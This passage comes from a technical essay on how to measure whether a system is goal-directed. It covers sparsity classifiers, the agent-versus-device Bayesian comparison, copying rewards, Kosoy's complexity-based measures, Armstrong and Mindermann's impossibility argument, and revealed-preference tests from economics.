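For a larger test, Xu and Rivera used Taxi, a standard practice environment with 500 states and 6 actions in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and deliver them to their destination. They could not sample evenly from all optimal policies, so they trained 50 policies on dense random rewards and 50 on sparse ones, each by trial and error for 10,000 episodes. Rewards were assigned to states, and in the sparse case only 1% of states had more than a tiny reward.

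This time the classifiers could tell sparse from dense. Their average error (log loss) on policies they had not seen fell below 0.2, where guessing would give 0.69. So sparsity does leave a mark on a policy when it is extreme enough. The question is whether that mark has anything to do with having a goal, and Xu and Rivera ran several checks on policies of other kinds:

| Policy | What one would expect | What the classifiers did |
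|---|---|---|
| Trained on the normal Taxi reward | Fairly sparse, since the main reward is for delivery | Rated it as dense |
| Same, with half of its stays changed to moves | Less goal-directed | Rated it further from random than the original |
| Same, with 70 to 80 actions scrambled so that it gets stuck in loops | Less goal-directed | Rated it about the same |
| Same, with its actions swapped in pairs | Much less goal-directed | Rated it about the same |

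The last check, which is the most telling, swaps north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. Picking up and dropping off usually change nothing, so the taxi still stays put wherever it did before, but whenever it moves, it drives in the opposite direction. A taxi that consistently drives away from its passengers might be optimal for some other reward, but it should hardly look exactly as goal-directed as the original. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays where it is. They also count the failure on the scrambled policies, which tested Wentworth's idea of coherence, as evidence against the classifiers, though they doubt whether his condition is the right one.

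They attribute the ordinary taxi's rating to the fact that it can collect the reward for a delivery only once, whereas a system with a random reward on some state can return and collect it repeatedly. This is plausible, but it suggests a flaw in the measure, because delivering a passenger and stopping is a very clear goal. If the classifier has learned to associate sparse rewards with returning repeatedly to a rewarded state, it will miss any goal that a system can finish.

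The amount of training should also affect the ratings, since a taxi that has practised more does its job better. In an earlier version of the experiment, which placed sparse rewards only on states where the run ends, the ratings favoured sparse rewards for up to about 10,000 episodes of training, then declined. In the later version, once training went beyond a trivial amount, the ratings stayed near the dense end however long it lasted. Xu and Rivera see an advantage in this, because one could train a classifier on briefly trained policies, which take little compute, and apply it to others. But if the score stays the same while a taxi gets better at reaching its destination, it is not clear that the score measures how far the taxi is pursuing that destination.

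The ratings also depended on what counted as sparse. When rewards in the sparse group covered 10% of the states instead of 1%, the same test policies were all rated considerably closer to the sparse end. Xu and Rivera call these experiments inconclusive and warn against putting much weight on them in either direction.

### One token at a time

The last experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. A language model has no obvious list of states to put rewards on, so Xu and Rivera varied the training signal instead. They trained copies of the model further on school mathematics problems. The dense version learned from its errors on every token, while the sparse versions learned from their errors on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens.

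They trained a classifier on these models' activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, and then tested it on models trained with a different set of mathematics problems. It correctly ranked one-token training as the sparsest, followed by ten-token training and then dense training. Its accuracy was above 70% for the dense models. It also labelled models trained with direct preference optimisation as sparse about 66% of the time. This method learns from pairs of better and worse answers and gives one signal for a whole text.

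This shows that a classifier can detect something about a model's training from its activations, and that the result carries over to new data. It is much less clear whether it shows anything about goals. If the chosen token changes at random each time, the average error on one token is the same as the average error on all of them, so the sparse and dense models are learning the same thing, but the sparse model gets a noisier signal. The classifier may have detected only how noisy the training was, or how much the model had learned. A sparse reward in a gridworld is different because it changes which policy is best.

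Xu and Rivera accept that the classifiers could be responding to quirks of the training process, and that outside toy examples nobody has a list of policies known to be goal-directed to check them against. They suggest replacing sparsity with a measure of how compressible a reward is. In all of these experiments, the labels recorded how each policy was produced, so a classifier could do well by recognising the production method, whether or not the policy was pursuing anything.

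## Is it enough to compare the goal explanation with a goal-free one?

Comparing the two explanations is enough only if the copying reward is left out of the list of goals or is penalized more heavily than the goal-free rule it copies. Otherwise, the goal explanation tends to tie or win whatever the system does.

The trouble with Dennett's lectern was that its supposed desire predicted nothing we didn't already know, so comparing the goal explanation with a goal-free one is still an obvious thing to try. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues give three examples. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to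 win at Go" is short. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

### Four goals against 280 trillion rules

Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation with two groups of hypotheses. A device hypothesis is a rule from inputs to moves. An agent hypothesis is a goal, plus the assumption that the system mostly makes the best moves towards it. Each group's probability for a series of moves is a weighted average over its members:

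P(moves | device) = Σ (weight of rule) × P(moves | rule)

P(moves | agent) = Σ (weight of goal) × P(moves | goal)

If the system is equally likely to be an agent or not before we see its moves, Bayes' theorem applies as it did in Xu and Rivera's coin toss. After we see the moves, the probability that the system is an agent is P(moves | agent) divided by the sum of P(moves | agent) and P(moves | not agent).

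The test world is a gridworld with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A device's move depends on its last move and on whether the next cell in that direction is empty or contains a wall or one of the balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. There are only four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the researchers compute the best moves from every position on the map.

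Both groups allow for mistakes. The system's error rate is unknown in advance, so the calculation for a goal averages over all possible rates. If a system makes *T* moves and each is the only best move towards a balloon, the series has a probability of 1/(*T* + 1) under that goal. For devices, every move starts with a probability of 1/4 in each situation. Each time the system repeats a move in the same situation, that move's probability rises, first to 2/5, then to 3/6, and so on.

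The short list of goals keeps the comparison from being trivial, because it has no reward for turning at walls or going round in circles. Suppose we replaced the balloons with the copying rewards for all 280 trillion rules, and gave them the same weights and the same allowance for mistakes as the rules. The two averages would then be equal for any series of moves, so a correct use of Bayes' theorem would give every system a 50% chance of being an agent.

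McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) raise a version of this objection in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. (McGregor also worked on *Agents and Devices*, under the name McGregor McGill.) They extend the result about copying rewards by proving that a policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of environment and success condition exactly when it is deterministic. They think the 2018 method assumes that agents and non-agents are already well-defined classes, and they question whether it can tell the two apart even in principle. Their point about the classes seems right, but Orseau and colleagues accept that every physical system can be described as either an agent or a non-agent, and they ask only which description predicts better for a given observer. The answer is useful to an observer who has a reason for their list of goals.

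### Six trajectories

Each result is a negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a group assigned to the whole series of moves. Lower is better. Guessing one of four moves at random gives ln 4 ≈ 1.39 per step.

| What the system did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
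| Reached the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Changed course from one balloon to another | 64.5 | 92.1, or 30.3 if goals may switch |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The device explanation has a low loss on circling because a few reactions account for all of it. Four reactions, each used about six times, would give a loss of about 18.1. The four goals explain circling worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of 34.7.

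The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the method still classifies the system as an agent. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. The gap in favour of the agent explanation is larger here (11.5) than for the direct trip to the magenta balloon (6.9), probably because a longer trip gives more evidence. So the method gives a probability that the system has one of the goals, which can be higher for a system that pursues its goal less efficiently.

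Orseau and colleagues say that a simple reaction to a wall in front predicts the wall-follower's moves far better than any goal involving a balloon. They add that one may be tempted to describe the system as wanting to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't on the list. Adding it would probably not have helped much, because it permits a move in any direction in the open and so wouldn't predict which way the system goes. A goal of patrolling along the walls in a particular direction would predict the moves very well. The verdict of "device" therefore depends on leaving that goal out, and a night watchman on patrol would get the same verdict.

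In the fifth case, the system headed for one balloon but, before reaching it, turned towards the green one. No single balloon explains both parts of the trip, so with fixed goals the device explanation wins by a factor of about a trillion. Orseau and colleagues also use a "switching prior", which lets the goal change at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). With this prior, the agent explanation wins by a factor of about 700 trillion.

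The switching prior also includes a penalty for changing goals, which Zhu and colleagues' snake example lacked. The penalty for each switch is about ln(*t* + 1) + ln 4. At step 20 this is 4.4, about the same as the penalty for guessing three moves, so a new goal has to explain more than three moves to outweigh it. Giving a wanderer a new goal at every step would incur a larger penalty than guessing. But the devices had no similar option to change their rule halfway, so the comparison somewhat favoured agents.

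In the last case, the calculation gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, although random guessing would have scored 138.6, which is better (lower) than either explanation. The calculation considers only the device and agent explanations. If we add random guessing as a third option and give all three equal prior probabilities, random guessing gets about 95%, the device 5% and the agent less than 1%.

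### Averaging over goals or picking the best

MacDermott and colleagues name *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau and colleagues, as the work closest to MEG. When the goal is unknown, MEG uses the utility function that fits best, whereas *Agents and Devices* averages over all the goals.

Suppose a system is already moving right along an open row and takes ten more steps right, towards a red balloon. The other three balloons are behind it. The red-balloon goal alone gives these moves a probability of 1/11, or a negative log probability of 2.40. The other goals fit so badly that they add almost nothing, so the average probability over all four is about 1/44, or a negative log probability of 3.78. The difference, ln 4 = 1.39, is the penalty for not knowing in advance which balloon the system would go for. Picking the best goal after seeing the moves leaves out this penalty.

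Statisticians use the same idea to compare models in general. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) writes the averaged probability as the best fit multiplied by an "Occam factor" between 0 and 1, which is 1/4 in this example. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) explains that this works because the probabilities a model gives to all possible data must add up to one, so the more data sets a model could produce, the less probability it can give each one on average.

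Whether we average or pick the best makes little difference with four balloons, but a great deal once copying rewards are on the list. The best-fitting copying reward would predict the 25 circling moves with a log loss of ln 26 = 3.3, compared with 18.0 for the devices, so picking the best would classify the circling system as an agent. Averaging over all the copying rewards would again give a draw.

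However, averaging is not enough without a strong goal-free alternative. Each copying reward has a weight of 1/4²⁴, so averaging adds at most 24 × ln 4 = 33.3 to the goal explanation's log loss, however long the record is. Random guessing's log loss grows by 1.39 with every move. If guessing were the only alternative, any system that followed one of the 280 trillion rules without error would count as an agent within about 30 moves.

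Averaging also makes the result depend on goals that nobody thinks the system has. In the ten-step example, the device average has a penalty of 5.66, so the agent explanation is ahead by 6.5 to 1. With 96 more balloons behind the system, the penalty for the average over goals would rise to about 7, and the device explanation would be ahead by more than 3 to 1, even though the system's moves would be exactly the same. This is somewhat reasonable, since almost any straight line across a floor full of balloons leads to one, but it means that the result can change because the list of goals is too long as well as because it is too short.

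### Planning for free

The test world uses four balloons for convenience. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues consider weighting every computable rule and every computable goal by the length of its program, an approach based on Kolmogorov complexity. The programs for devices then include planners with goals written into them. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes a longer program than describing its goal, plus a fixed length for the planner, so even an endless record can favor the agent explanation only by a limited amount.

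To get round this, they suggest a speed prior for devices, which penalises a program for its running time as well as its length. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposes a version that halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length and again each time its running time doubles. A device that contains a planner now gets less weight, because planning takes time.

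But the agent explanation isn't penalized for planning time. Orseau and colleagues warn that the penalty on devices may then be so large that every system whose rule can be rewritten as a goal is classified as an agent. Suppose a rule takes 50 bits to write down and about a million steps (2²⁰) to run. As a device, it scores 50 + 20 = 70 bits. Its copying reward might take 55 bits, five of them for the instruction to give a reward of 1 whenever the system does what the rule prescribes. The agent score omits the time needed to work out the reward or the best move, so it is 15 bits lower than the device score.

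Their fix is to penalize agents, for example by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. The copying reward then has a penalty of 110 bits, and the device scores better. But the penalty isn't scaled to the problem it is meant to fix. A goal that takes 500 bits to describe is penalized another 500 bits even if the planning is easy, and if a rule runs for long enough, its copying reward still scores better than the rule itself.

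The repair also depends on the choice of speed prior. Filan and colleagues show that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 2002 version roughly doubles the penalty on a program's length and also penalizes its running time. The device in the example then has a penalty of 100 + 20 = 120 bits, so the copying reward is still preferred after the repair.

Penalizing agents for planning time too would be more natural, but a planning system would then receive about the same penalty under both descriptions, apart from the fixed amount for the planner, and the speed prior would achieve nothing. Orseau and colleagues didn't need any of this in their experiments, where they weighted the four goals equally and the devices equally.

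### What counts as having no goal

The ten steps to the right also show how much depends on the goal-free explanation. Here the agent explanation is always the average over the four balloons, at a cost of 3.78:

| Goal-free explanation | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A random move at every step | 13.86 | Goal ahead by 24,000 to 1 |
| A random policy, with one fixed move for each cell | 13.86 | Goal ahead by 24,000 to 1 |
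| The average over all reactive devices | 5.66 | Goal ahead by 6.5 to 1 |
| The single rule "keep going", with an unknown error rate | 2.40 | Rule ahead by 4 to 1 |

Random moves, the baseline in MEG, are the easiest to beat because they predict no regularity. Random policies do no better here because the system never enters the same cell twice, but they do much better when a system repeats itself. If it circles round four cells for 25 steps, only the first four moves are uncertain under a random policy, so the total log loss is 5.5 nats, compared with 34.7 under random moves.

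Xu and Rivera use random policies as their baseline, but they call it a very poor one for highly coherent policies, because a classifier can tell the two apart so easily that its scores cluster near 0 or 1. They suggest comparing in stages, first sparse rewards with dense ones and then dense rewards with random policies, and multiplying the two ratios. This may make the score easier to estimate, but the product is by definition the original ratio, so the baseline is still random policies. They also say the device mixture in *Agents and Devices* seems more elegant than their own approach.

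Giving devices more information doesn't necessarily make them harder to beat. If their moves could also depend on their position, each new cell would be a new situation, and the total log loss over the ten steps would again be 13.86.

The "keep going" rule seems like an unfair comparison, because we chose it after seeing the system keep going. Just as we can write a copying reward for any record, we can write a device that makes exactly the recorded moves, and it will explain the record better than any goal. Averaging over devices prevents this by giving "keep going" no more weight than any other rule. But if the system is a ball on a smooth floor, we had good reason to expect it to keep going before we saw it move, so the last row of the table is the right comparison. Orseau and colleagues allow for this by saying that the weights could depend on what the observer already knows.

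Even an agent that acts randomly can have a goal. McGregor and colleagues use an example based on the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. In a simple version, a driver has to go straight on at the first junction and turn at the second, but the junctions look alike and the driver can't remember having passed one. A driver who always turns or never turns will fail. Tossing a fair coin at each junction works a quarter of the time, and no other policy without memory does as well. MEG would give the driver who tosses a coin a score of zero.

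An experimenter can avoid having to decide how a system without goals would behave by comparing the same system's behavior in two versions of a task. Arghal and colleagues built grids with two equally short routes to the goal square and put a useless key on one route. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% on the same grids without it. This suggests that the key affected the model's route, but a simple reaction to nearby keys could have had the same effect.

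## Can a penalty on complicated rewards do the work?

A penalty on complicated rewards excludes most copying rewards, but a simple policy has a simple copying reward. "Give 1 for every switch" is about as short as "give 1 for every step in A", so the penalty does not exclude the pendulum's copying reward. A better test is how much shorter the goal is than the policy it explains. We can calculate this difference after choosing a language for describing goals and policies, but in a small gridworld that choice can determine the result.

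### Seventy bits of moves

Suppose a system moves around a floor of 6 by 6 cells with four possible moves, and the run ends when it reaches the top right corner. A policy has to give a move for each of the other 35 cells. Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits, so specifying the whole policy takes 70 bits.

Now suppose the policy always takes a shortest route to the corner. Instead of listing the moves, we can name the corner as one of 36 cells, which takes log₂ 36, or about 5 bits. In the ten other cells in the corner's row or column, only one move is best. In each of the remaining 25, two moves are equally good, so we need one more bit per cell to record which one the system takes. The total is about 30 bits, 40 fewer than listing the moves.

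| Description | Bits | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| List of moves | 70 | 0 |
| Corner as goal, plus ties | 30 | 40 |
| The same with five mistakes | 54 | 16 |
| Copying reward | 70 | 0 |

The third row shows that the saving shrinks gradually when a system makes mistakes. If five of the 25 cells with ties have a wrong move, we need 5 bits to specify the number of mistakes and 18 to specify their locations. The copying reward saves nothing, because it must specify the rewarded move in every cell.

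A saving of 40 bits is very unlikely to be luck. Even if any of the 36 cells can be the goal, a random policy has only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of taking a shortest route from every cell. In general, at most one policy in 2^*k* can have a description *k* bits shorter than the list, because there are too few short descriptions for more.

But a policy of always going up still takes 70 bits to list, while the reward "1 for going up" takes about 2, so the same count would make this policy much more goal-directed than the one that heads for the corner. The comparison is unfair because we wrote the reward as a rule and the policy as a list. If we allow policies to be rules too, "always go up" also takes about 2 bits, and describing it by its reward saves nothing. Unfortunately, the corner-seeker may then have a short rule as well, such as "go up, and at the top go right". This rule is hardly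 longer than naming the corner, so most of the 40 bits disappear.

### Kosoy's definition

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy ran into a general version of this difficulty when trying to define goal-directedness from behaviour alone. As in *Agents and Devices*, a program of fixed length can do the planning, so an optimal policy can be described briefly as "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs". If we measure complexity only by description length, the policy can never be much more complicated than the goal and beliefs that explain it.

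Kosoy's first solution was to charge for computation as well as length. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + *g*

Here ζ is the beliefs we ascribe to the system, which give the probabilities of what it will observe next after any history. "At least as well" means that π′ has at least as much expected utility as π under those beliefs. D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures, in bits, how far ζ departs from ζ₀, a standard prior that favours simple environments.

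C stands for complexity. To find it for a policy or a reward, we write a program that builds a circuit, and the circuit then computes the policy or reward step by step. C is a weighted sum of the program's length, the time and memory needed to build the circuit, and the time and memory needed to run it. For a trained system, building the circuit roughly corresponds to training, and running it corresponds to use. The times enter as logarithms, so that searching for an answer adds about as much to C as storing it. For example, a route of ten moves with four options per move takes 20 bits to write down. Trying all 4¹⁰ routes takes about 2²⁰ attempts, and the base-2 logarithm of that is also 20.

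The definition covers every policy that does as well as π, so a system gets no credit for needless complication. The 25 bits for ties no longer matter, because a policy that settles the ties by a simple rule reaches the corner just as fast. On an open floor, the corner-seeker scores about 0, much like the policy of always going up. To score high, a system needs a goal that is easy to state but hard to achieve. Checkmate is a good candidate, since the rules of chess fit on a page but playing well takes a lot of either search or stored knowledge.

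Kosoy also penalizes the computation needed to evaluate the reward. This avoids the problem with speed priors in *Agents and Devices*, because computing a reward for obeying a slow rule requires running that rule to check whether the system obeyed.

Kosoy leaves the weights on time and memory open, and they matter a lot on a small floor. A search that spreads out from the corner one cell at a time needs perhaps a few hundred steps, which adds eight or nine bits at a weight of 1. With a larger weight, even this search starts to look like an achievement. If the weights are zero, planning on any finite floor adds only the fixed length of the planner.

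### Doing without the prices

Kosoy later realised that the definition also works without penalising computation. In this unbounded form, Kolmogorov complexity K replaces C, and ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No program can compute this prior exactly or find the best policy under it, so the short program that caused the difficulty, "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs", doesn't exist. AIXI, which follows the best policy under such a prior, gets an infinite score, while a computable policy gets a finite score, which is high if every program that does as well is much longer than the goal.

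In either form, the penalty has to cover beliefs as well as rewards. Suppose a system on the 6-by-6 floor reaches the corner from every cell, but by winding routes. We could say it believes that invisible walls block every other route. If describing the walls took no bits, this explanation would need only the 5 bits for the corner and save 65, which is more than the 40 saved for a system that goes straight there. But this floor has room for about 33 trillion mazes in which exactly one route joins any two cells, so specifying the right one takes 45 bits. The saving falls to 20 bits, which seems fair for a system that always reaches the corner but takes indirect routes.

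Kosoy meant the term D(ζ₀‖ζ) to penalize dogmatic beliefs, but it seems to penalize some of them too little. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, the system expects to be punished for departing from π but keeps a small share of its belief, roughly ε, on the ordinary prior. The divergence depends on the size of that share, not on how complicated the threat is. If ε is a thousandth, the divergence is at most about 10 bits, however long π is. As long as the expected future reward from π is high enough, any policy that does as well under this prior has to copy π. A policy with no goal that takes a million bits to write down could then score close to a million.

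*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of a research programme on the mathematics of agents, gives a later version, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), that appears to close the gap. The beliefs must now be the Solomonoff prior of some universal programming language. The score is how well the policy maximises the utility function under that prior, minus the joint Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function and the language. ADAM is the highest score over all utility functions and languages. One can still choose a language whose prior predicts a bad outcome for every departure from π, but π then has to be written into the language, so the penalty includes all of π's complexity.

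### The wrapper objection

A commenter on Kosoy's first definition raised the copying reward again, starting from a construction that Leike and colleagues had used in their work on reward modelling. It rewards the system only while the system has done exactly what a given policy would do. In programming terms, this reward is a wrapper, a few lines of code around the policy that compare its output with the system's action. The wrapper has the same length whatever policy is inside. The commenter argued that any deterministic policy therefore maximises a reward whose code is longer than the policy's own by only a small constant, so a penalty on complicated rewards can't distinguish policies that have goals from those that don't.

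Kosoy replied that this overhead is far too high. A reward that contains the policy is about as complex as the policy, which gives a *g* of about 0. A high *g* requires a reward much simpler than the policy, so the overhead would have to be strongly negative.

The commenter then asked how that could ever happen, since we can turn the wrapped reward back into the policy by taking whichever action it rewards, so any trick that shortens the reward also shortens the policy. Kosoy agreed that this is true of the wrapped reward, but not necessarily of others. A policy's score is the highest it gets with any reward, so the wrapper guarantees every policy a score of at least about 0, and some policies can score higher with a different reward.

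This seems to settle the matter for the copying reward. The policy is easy to recover from that reward because the system is rewarded immediately for each action, whereas recovering it from a reward for checkmate requires planning through the whole game. The commenter's second question remains a concern, though, in environments where planning takes little compute, such as a small gridworld. There, every policy is easy to recover from its reward, so none can score much above 0.

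### What Kosoy has shown

Some of ADAM's properties are easy to check, according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. A computable policy can't score higher than its Kolmogorov complexity plus a constant, which suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores. Changing the language used to measure complexity changes the score by at most a constant.

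Many of the properties we would want the measure to have are still conjectures. Kosoy expects most random policies to score low, even though most of them are complex. A random string of a million bits has no short description, but that doesn't make it good at anything. In the table for the 6-by-6 floor, we could prove the equivalent claim just by counting descriptions, but for ADAM it remains unproved. Under the first definition, the claim would be false, because the gap in that definition means a long random policy could score highly through a dogmatic prior.

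Kosoy also asks how densely the possible scores are spread, and how high a policy can score if it can run on a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The second question matters for gridworlds because a policy that reacts only to the current cell needs just one internal state. Such a machine has a short description, which limits the policy's score, but nobody knows whether any such machine comes close to that limit.

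The most ambitious conjecture was that we can infer a policy's utility function if the policy is agentic enough. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, but there might be one for a very capable agent. Kosoy proposed that if one policy is perfectly optimal for two computable utility functions, in the sense of AIXI, then the two must agree about the distant future, apart from some harmless differences. According to a later note, the conjecture is false in that form, though other versions may hold. An earlier, similar statement is probably false too. So a high ADAM score would mean that some simple goal explains the policy well, but it wouldn't guarantee that only one does.

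### The shortest planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about simplicity. They explain a person's behaviour with a planner and a reward, both of which are free to vary. The natural idea is to choose the pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

Their proof that this fails has two steps. First, running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. Second, we can build each of the degenerate pairs, such as the greedy planner with the copying reward, by adding a few instructions to the policy. Those pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations available.

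A related argument is that reversing the reward in any planner-reward pair, and adding an instruction for the planner to reverse it back, gives a new pair that produces the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to think that someone who eats chocolate likes it, rather than that they hate it and always act against their own wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, mainly because a true account has to contain all of a person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to get such differences right. They add that people disagree about what counts as a bias, so any particular answer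 contains information that isn't in the behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, but the pessimistic conclusion doesn't depend on it, because simplicity would give us no reason to choose the true pair even if it were exactly as simple as the degenerate ones.

Most of this doesn't apply to Kosoy's measure. Kosoy fixes the planner by assuming that the system maximises expected utility under its beliefs, more or less well, which rules out the reversed sign. The copying reward scores about 0 because Kosoy looks for the largest gap between the goal and the behaviour it explains. Armstrong and Mindermann look instead for the explanation with the smallest total length, and the copying reward does as well as anything on that test.

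Their first step still matters. If running the planner on the reward is a short program, no goal can be much simpler than the policy, and the gap Kosoy measures can't be large. Kosoy avoids this only by penalizing planning time or by using a prior under which no program can plan perfectly. Neither helps much on a floor with 36 cells and known rules, where a short program finds the best move almost immediately.

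Kosoy's overview presents the measure as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that one can't ascribe a utility function from behaviour alone. That may overstate the result, because fixing the planner is the kind of normative assumption they said we would need. The assumption is natural when asking whether a system behaves like an efficient maximiser. But Kosoy would also like to apply the theory to learning human values, and people whose spending depends on their social security numbers are not efficient maximisers, so the assumption could produce a simple utility function that isn't theirs.

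### Which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann give an extreme example, a language in which the string "0" stands for the true pair of planner and reward and every other pair has an enormously long description. The simplest pair in that language is the true one, but only because the language was designed that way. Their results require a "reasonable" language, meaning one that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as choosing the action with the highest reward. They note that defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

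The usual defence is that the choice of language changes an object's complexity by at most a constant. We can run a program written in one language in another by adding an interpreter, which has the same length for every program. So the object's complexity in the two languages differs by at most the length of an interpreter.

Kosoy counts this as an advantage of ADAM over an older measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which defines a policy's intelligence as its expected utility under the Solomonoff prior. Their measure has no useful guarantee of this kind. In some languages, a stupid policy such as repeating one action forever gets the top score. Changing the language can shift ADAM scores by a constant, but it can't turn an infinite score into a low one.

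A constant difference between languages matters little when the scores are large. If a chess program takes billions of bits to describe, an interpreter of a few thousand bits makes little difference. On the 6-by-6 floor, the whole policy takes 70 bits. A ten-byte interpreter takes 80, which is more than the policy and twice the 40 bits that the corner goal saved. Changing the language could then reverse the conclusion about whether the corner-seeker has a goal, without violating the theorem. Universal measures of complexity therefore give the least guidance in toy environments, where researchers test most of their definitions. This is an inference from the general theorem, not a published result about gridworlds, but it seems hard to avoid.

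The problem is even worse in the two-cell world, where listing a policy takes 2 bits and naming the cell that the system heads for takes 1. Describing "go to A" as a goal therefore saves one bit, but we would need another bit to mark the description as a goal rather than a list, which cancels the saving. A language with a one-bit code for "keep switching" would also shorten the pendulum's description by just as much.

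A researcher can settle on a language before looking at any behaviour. The table at the start of this section uses one in which goals are cells and policies are lists. Its figures are exact, with no unknown constant, and the copying reward gets no advantage. But choosing a language that can name any cell in 5 bits and needs at least 70 to describe a patrol along the walls already involves an assumption about what goals are like. A security company might prefer to give patrols the short codes. Choosing a language is much the same as choosing target variables, except that an unlisted goal needs a long description instead of being impossible.

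A larger test would make the language matter less. Suppose we put the same system in 100 different mazes, with walls that everyone can see and exactly one route between any two cells, and it goes straight to the top right corner each time. Its moves take 70 bits to list for each maze, or 7,000 in all, while the goal still takes 5. An interpreter of a few hundred bits could no longer make the list the shorter description. The larger test would rule out an arbitrary list of moves, but a short program that searches any maze for the top right corner would describe the system as briefly as the goal does. Whether the goal is then the better explanation depends on how many bits we count for the search.

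## Which of these restrictions are principled?

None of the restrictions is fully principled, if that means having a reason behind it beyond giving pendulums a low score. Fixing the target variables in advance comes closest, as long as the researcher also changes the environment and checks whether the inferred goal still predicts what the system does. Four questions help to compare the restrictions:

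- Exclusion: does the restriction keep a large share of policies from getting a high score?
- Redescription: does the verdict stay the same if someone describes the same environment differently?
- Advance choice: did the researcher choose the restriction before seeing the behaviour?
- New behaviour: does the inferred goal predict behaviour that nobody used to infer it?

### Could random choices pass?

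Economists face a similar problem when they ask whether any utility function explains what a shopper buys. Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods when a second was cheaper, and on another day buys the second when the first was cheaper. If the shopper always prefers having more, no utility function on baskets fits both purchases. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) explains that if the purchases contain no such conflict, either between two baskets or through a chain of them, then some utility function fits them all. This test allows almost any tastes, but a shopper can still fail it because utility may depend only on what is in the basket. If utility could also depend on the day of purchase, any shopper's purchases would fit some utility function.

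A shopper may also pass because the test was too easy. If one day's budget could buy everything the other day's could and more, two purchases that each use up that day's budget can't conflict. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring a test's power as the chance that random choices fail it. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, calculated this for two experiments. In one, where participants divided money between themselves and a partner, random choices would have failed 75% of the time, and 9% of participants failed. In the other, where participants traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, random choices would have failed 91% of the time, and 44% of participants failed.

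Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, combines the two figures by subtraction:

predictive success = hit rate − area

The hit rate is how often the theory is right, and the area is the share of possible outcomes that the theory allows. The first experiment scores 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 and the second 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47. *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) uses Selten's measure because a pass could otherwise mean that "almost anything goes".

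The same subtraction works for policies. Suppose copying rewards are allowed. The theory that a deterministic system's policy is uniquely optimal for some reward is then always right, but it also allows every deterministic policy. Its hit rate and area are both 1, so its predictive success is 0. With state-based rewards in the ten-cell world, the theory allows only ten policies out of ten billion. If a system follows one of those ten, the theory scores almost 1.

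The area has to be calculated because a restriction can sound strict but exclude nothing. Economists often require utility functions to be concave, which roughly means that extra goods add less and less. Crawford and De Rock's survey includes a theorem that if a shopper's purchases fit some utility function with no point of complete satisfaction, they also fit a concave one. Requiring a reward to be non-constant is similarly weak, since the copying reward already meets that condition.

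The result also depends on what we mean by random. Andreoni and colleagues give an example with two budgets and two participants, in which uniformly random choices fail about 12% of the time. They then build imaginary participants by recombining the real participants' choices. Depending on where those choices lie, the imaginary participants fail either 25% of the time or never. In goal-directedness research, a restriction could likewise exclude most random policies but hardly any of the policies that training produces, which are the ones researchers want to measure.

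### Maurice stays at home

The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), discusses Maurice, whose preferences seem to go in a circle. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, but he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He explains that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down mountaineering, but not if he has turned down Rome. If these two ways of staying at home count as different outcomes, the circle disappears.

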